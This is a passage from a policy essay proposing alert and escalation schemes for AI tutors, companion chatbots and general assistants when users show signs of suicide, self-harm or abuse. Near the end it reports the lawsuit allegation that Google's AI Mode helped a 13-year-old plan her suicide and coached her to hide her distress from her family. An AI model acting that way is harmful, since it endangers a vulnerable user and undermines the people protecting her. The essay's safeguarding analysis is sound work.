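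This proposal for a tutor like Beth's adds the missing part.

| Sign | What the tutor does | Who hears | What they see | Notice to Beth | If the recipient may be the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak sign, such as working late or "I hate this" | Carries on, with a kind word if it fits | Nobody | Nothing | A general notice about alerts before she starts | Does not arise |
| An ambiguous remark, or several weak signs | Acknowledges it, asks once whether she is safe, and suggests an adult and a helpline | The safeguarding lead by the next school day, unless she plainly meant the maths | The remark, her answer and the lines around them | The tutor tells her that the lead will see it | The alert goes to a deputy or the headteacher |
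| Self-harm or suicidal thoughts, with no sign of immediate danger | Does the same and offers a live counsellor | The lead that day, or the person on call at night | Her exact words | The tutor tells her first and asks which adult she would like to talk to | The lead speaks to her before anyone rings home |
| Abuse or violence | Thanks her for telling, gives a child helpline and does not investigate | The lead that day, or the person on call at once if she is unsafe now | Her exact words | The tutor tells her first | Nobody contacts the accused parent, and the headteacher takes over if she has accused the lead |
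| A plan or intent to act now | Keeps the conversation open and connects her to a crisis service | The person on call by telephone, then 999 if nobody answers within minutes | Her name, her location and what she wrote | The tutor tells her, unless this would increase the danger | Emergency staff learn who at home may be dangerous |

The last row requires someone on call at night. A school could share a rota with other schools or pay the supplier to provide one. If nobody is on call, the tutor should at least put anyone in immediate danger through to a crisis service that is open.

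People disagree about whether the tutor should ask its single question. Supporters can point out that a low-burden test is most useful between Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. Opponents worry that a lonely child will take the question as an invitation and confide in the maths software. The Department for Education's rule against eliciting disclosures favours the opponents. I would allow only one question, about safety, but the department would need to make clear that its standards permit it.

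Under the standards, products should avoid phrases such as "I think", so that pupils don't mistake software for a person. The tutor therefore shouldn't say it is worried about Beth, but it can say, "That sounds hard. Are you safe right now?"

Another of the standards could harm a pupil in crisis. The Department for Education expects tutors to have hard time limits, after which the software ends the session and blocks the pupil until a teacher or administrator resets it. If Beth reaches her limit at midnight, just after disclosing that she wants to die, the tutor may shut her out while the teachers who could override the limit are asleep. A supplier should make the limit end the maths but keep crisis help available.

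People also disagree about whether to ring home after an ambiguous remark. Meta alerts supervising parents in such cases. Parents often know things that the school doesn't, and they are there at night. But Meta also says in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that sending too many notifications could make them less useful. Unlike Meta, a school can have its lead speak to Beth first, and I think it nearly always should unless the danger is immediate.

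A school should not rely on any version of this scheme as its whole plan for preventing suicide. Teismann and colleagues warn that screening questionnaires in schools can give staff a false sense of security, and a dashboard with no alerts could do the same. They suggest that approaches that reach every pupil may work better in schools than trying to identify the few at risk.

### A scheme for companions

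Companion apps need a scheme that accounts for both adults and teenagers. Adults can usually decide who hears about their troubles, while teenagers need some protection even when they don't want it.

| Sign | What the chatbot does | Who hears | What they see | Notice to the user | If the recipient may be the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness or loneliness | Listens, and encourages contact with other people | Nobody | Nothing | A plain explanation of the alert rules at the start | Does not arise |
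| A hint, or a passive wish to be dead | Asks directly about suicide and about what makes help hard to seek | Nobody | Nothing | A reminder of the rules if the user asks | The chatbot suggests someone else |
| Active suicidal thoughts, with no plan | Offers a live counsellor and help with telling a friend | For adults, nobody. For teenagers, a reviewer, then a parent or another adult they chose in advance | That suicide came up | Before any alert | The reviewer uses the other adult or a child protection service |
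| A plan or intent, but not for today | Does the same and asks what would make the next few days safer | A reviewer, then the adult's trusted contact or the teenager's parent or chosen adult | That the concern is serious, and how soon help is needed | Before the alert, with time to make contact first | The user or reviewer can block that contact |
| A plan or intent to act now | Brings in a live counsellor if the user agrees | The contact, then emergency services if no gentler step works | Emergency staff get the name, location and key messages | At the time, unless this would increase the danger | The company skips the contact and warns emergency staff |
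| Violence at home | Gives a confidential abuse service and advice on using it safely | For adults, nobody without consent unless life is in immediate danger. For teenagers, a reviewer, then child protection | What the user disclosed | Before the alert, if it is safe | The company never alerts the accused person |

Unlike with OpenAI's Trusted Contact, the friend would learn how soon help is needed. A message such as "Please try to reach her tonight" reveals little more about the conversation, but it could lead the friend to leave a party early.

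The hardest choice is what to do when an adult says they will kill themselves tonight and refuses every offer of help. Meta is building a way to contact emergency services in such cases, while OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer them to the police. A call may save someone nobody else knows is in danger, but a company that makes such calls will also send police to many people who would have lived anyway, and may stop others from confiding.

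I narrowly favour calling, on two conditions. A counsellor should try to speak to the user first, since a counsellor can judge the danger and the user's ability to make decisions better than a reviewer can. The company should also have told the user about the rule before they started to confide, because some adults would choose a service that never calls, and they should be able to find one.

Telling users about the rule is itself controversial. In *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, Schenck (2026) found unreleased code in Google's app for a banner that would tell children that "safety notifications are on" and that Gemini will notify a parent if it detects chats about hurting themselves. Schenck wondered whether the banner might stop teenagers from sharing their struggles, leaving their parents knowing even less.

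That could well happen. If the banner is released, Google could make it less alarming by explaining what the parent would see and letting the child name a second adult. Meta notified parents and teenagers before it began sending alerts about Instagram searches, so advance notice is at least practical.

People also disagree about who should set these duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for legal duties on companion companies over voluntary commitments. Bonifacic's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that child safety experts similarly want OpenAI to prove it can be trusted before anyone accepts its product for teenagers. They have a point, since a company can quietly drop a voluntary scheme when it becomes expensive.

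The opposite worry is that companies will write stock replies to satisfy a law, or end any conversation that could get them sued. A law could reduce that risk by leaving the wording of replies to clinicians and instead requiring companies to staff their reviews at night, tell users the rules and offer a second recipient for alerts. It could also require them to publish data on false alarms and missed cases, so that outsiders can check whether the thresholds make sense.

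### When a general assistant plays both parts

ChatGPT and Gemini can mark a pupil's essay in the afternoon and discuss the same pupil's troubles at night. A lawsuit that a North Carolina family filed against Google in November 2026 shows how poorly such use can fit the usual categories of tutor and companion. The details that follow are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), published by the family's lawyers, a 13-year-old identified as Emma began using Google's AI Mode heavily in December 2025. It had appeared in Google search on her school-issued laptop without her looking for a chatbot. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, and the lawsuit alleges that it diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. Deccan Chronicle's *Google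 AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) reports that many of the messages described anxiety and depression.

According to the complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the school's separate monitoring software eventually flagged a document titled "Funeral", and its alert let school staff intervene. Google's own products allegedly sent no alert. The family is suing partly under California's companion chatbot law, so a court may have to decide whether a search tool on a school laptop counts as a companion.

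If the allegations are true, the assistant had months of evidence, while the monitoring software had one document. A company isn't exempt from the companion scheme just because it calls its product a search tool, or from the school scheme just because nobody at the school chose the product for tutoring.

In most of these cases, who is told about a user's distress should depend on the type of account, and how the assistant replies should depend on the conversation. Alerts from a school account would go to the safeguarding lead, even if the pupil has been talking about her feelings for weeks. Alerts from a teenager's personal account would go to a parent or another adult the teenager has chosen, even if the conversation began with homework. An adult who asks for help with a spreadsheet and then mentions suicide would be asked the same questions, and have the same say over who is told, as an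 adult using a companion app.

The rule still leaves a gap on school laptops, where pupils may use an assistant without signing in, or through a personal account. The assistant's developer may then not know which school to contact, while the school may assume that its monitoring software covers everything. Before a school switches on a general assistant, it should agree in writing which company will send the alert, and test the alert one evening with a message like Beth's. If no call or alert has come by the next morning, the school should keep the assistant switched off until someone has fixed the problem.
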